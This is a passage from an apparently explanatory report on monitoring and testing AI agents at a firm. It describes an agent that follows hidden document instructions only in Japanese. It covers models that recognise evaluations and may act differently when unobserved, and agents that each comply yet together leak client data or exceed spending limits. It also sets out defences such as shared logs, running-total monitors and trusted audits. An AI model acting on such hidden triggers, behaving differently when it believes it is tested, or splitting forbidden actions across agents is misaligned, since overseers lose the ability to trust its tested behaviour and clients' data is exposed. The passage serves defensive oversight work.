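Suppose the document agent obeys instructions hidden in a document only if the document is in Japanese. If April's documents were all in English, its trace would be identical to that of an agent without the flaw. The statistical limits from clean runs do not cover Japanese documents, because they apply only to situations like the ones in the sample.

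Testers can create the missing situation, but the agent may recognise that it is being tested. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) reports that frontier models can often do this, though the results depend on how researchers measure it. The choice of model used to produce the examples of real use accounted for 11.25 per cent of the variance and could change the ranking of the models under test.

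Another measure is how often a model writes that it may be in a test. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites a rate of about 9 per cent of transcripts for Claude Opus 4.7 in one alignment evaluation. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found extremely low rates in its own tests, but treats them as a lower bound because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

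A model's recognition that it is being tested matters only if it changes the model's behaviour, and the evidence on this is mixed. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes work by Schoen and colleagues, who changed how often models acted covertly by adding or removing reasoning about being in a test. It also describes work by Knecht and colleagues, who found that similar changes had at most small effects on the answers of open-weight reasoning models. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that an absence of observed failures does not establish that a model is reliable across settings.

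Runtime evidence has an advantage here because it comes from real work. If the firm monitors all of the agent's use, it need not ask whether the agent would behave the same way unmonitored. It does need to ask if it installs the agent in an office without the monitor. For rare situations, the firm still needs staged tests and a control such as the gateway's block, which works the same way whether or not the agent believes it is in a test.

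### Agents that each comply

Suppose the firm also runs a billing agent, and neither agent may send an outsider a client's name together with that client's settlement amount.

| | Document agent | Billing agent |
|---|---|---|
| What it sends to the same consultant | Client names and case numbers | Case numbers and settlement amounts |
| Verdict on its own policy | Complies | Complies |

The consultant can use the case numbers to match every name to an amount. Each agent can truthfully claim that it did not send both the names and the amounts, but these claims do not show that nobody received both. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) proves more generally that two agents that cannot reach a forbidden capability alone can reach it together if it requires a combination of abilities.

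Agents can also cause harm together when each one follows its own policy. If ten agents each have a payment limit of $5,000 and each pays $4,000 to the same fraudulent supplier, the firm loses $40,000 even though none exceeded its limit. *SoK* (2026), a review of security in multi-agent systems, notes that truthful reports can lead a group of agents to a false belief. Agents may also serve people with competing aims, and *Worse Together* (2026) found that giving each user a separate agent can itself create coordination problems that matter for safety.

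Agents' individual error rates also do not show how often they will fail together. Suppose two agents check outgoing emails and each misses 1 per cent of violations. Both would miss 1 violation in 10,000 if their misses were independent, but 1 in 100 if they always missed the same ones. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) describes evidence that agents built on the same model can fail together, so a firm cannot simply multiply their error rates.

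A shared record lets the firm check the agents as a group, because it puts both agents' actions in one trace, in order, with the same identifiers for cases and recipients. The firm can then write a rule that no outside recipient may receive both the name and the amount for the same case. A monitor can enforce it by keeping, for each recipient, a list of cases whose names the agents have sent and a list of cases whose amounts they have sent. An email that would put a case on both lists breaks the rule. Li and colleagues take a similar approach in AEGIS's check for hidden channels between agents.

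Pandey and colleagues tested a running total on a single agent, and the same method could work for a group. In 22 of 60 runs, an agent using Qwen3-30B disclosed more of a calendar in total than its user had agreed to, although each disclosure was allowed on its own. With a guard that compared each action with the agent's purpose, this still happened in 20 of 60 runs. A guard that tracked the total prevented every such case and blocked none of 120 harmless runs.

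The firm still has to know which combinations and totals to forbid, and every agent has to write to the shared record. Sharing a record is harder if the billing agent belongs to another company. Neither company could detect the disclosure from its own log, and exchanging logs would reveal confidential emails. They could give both logs to an auditor they trust, who would check the joint rule and tell them only whether it was broken.
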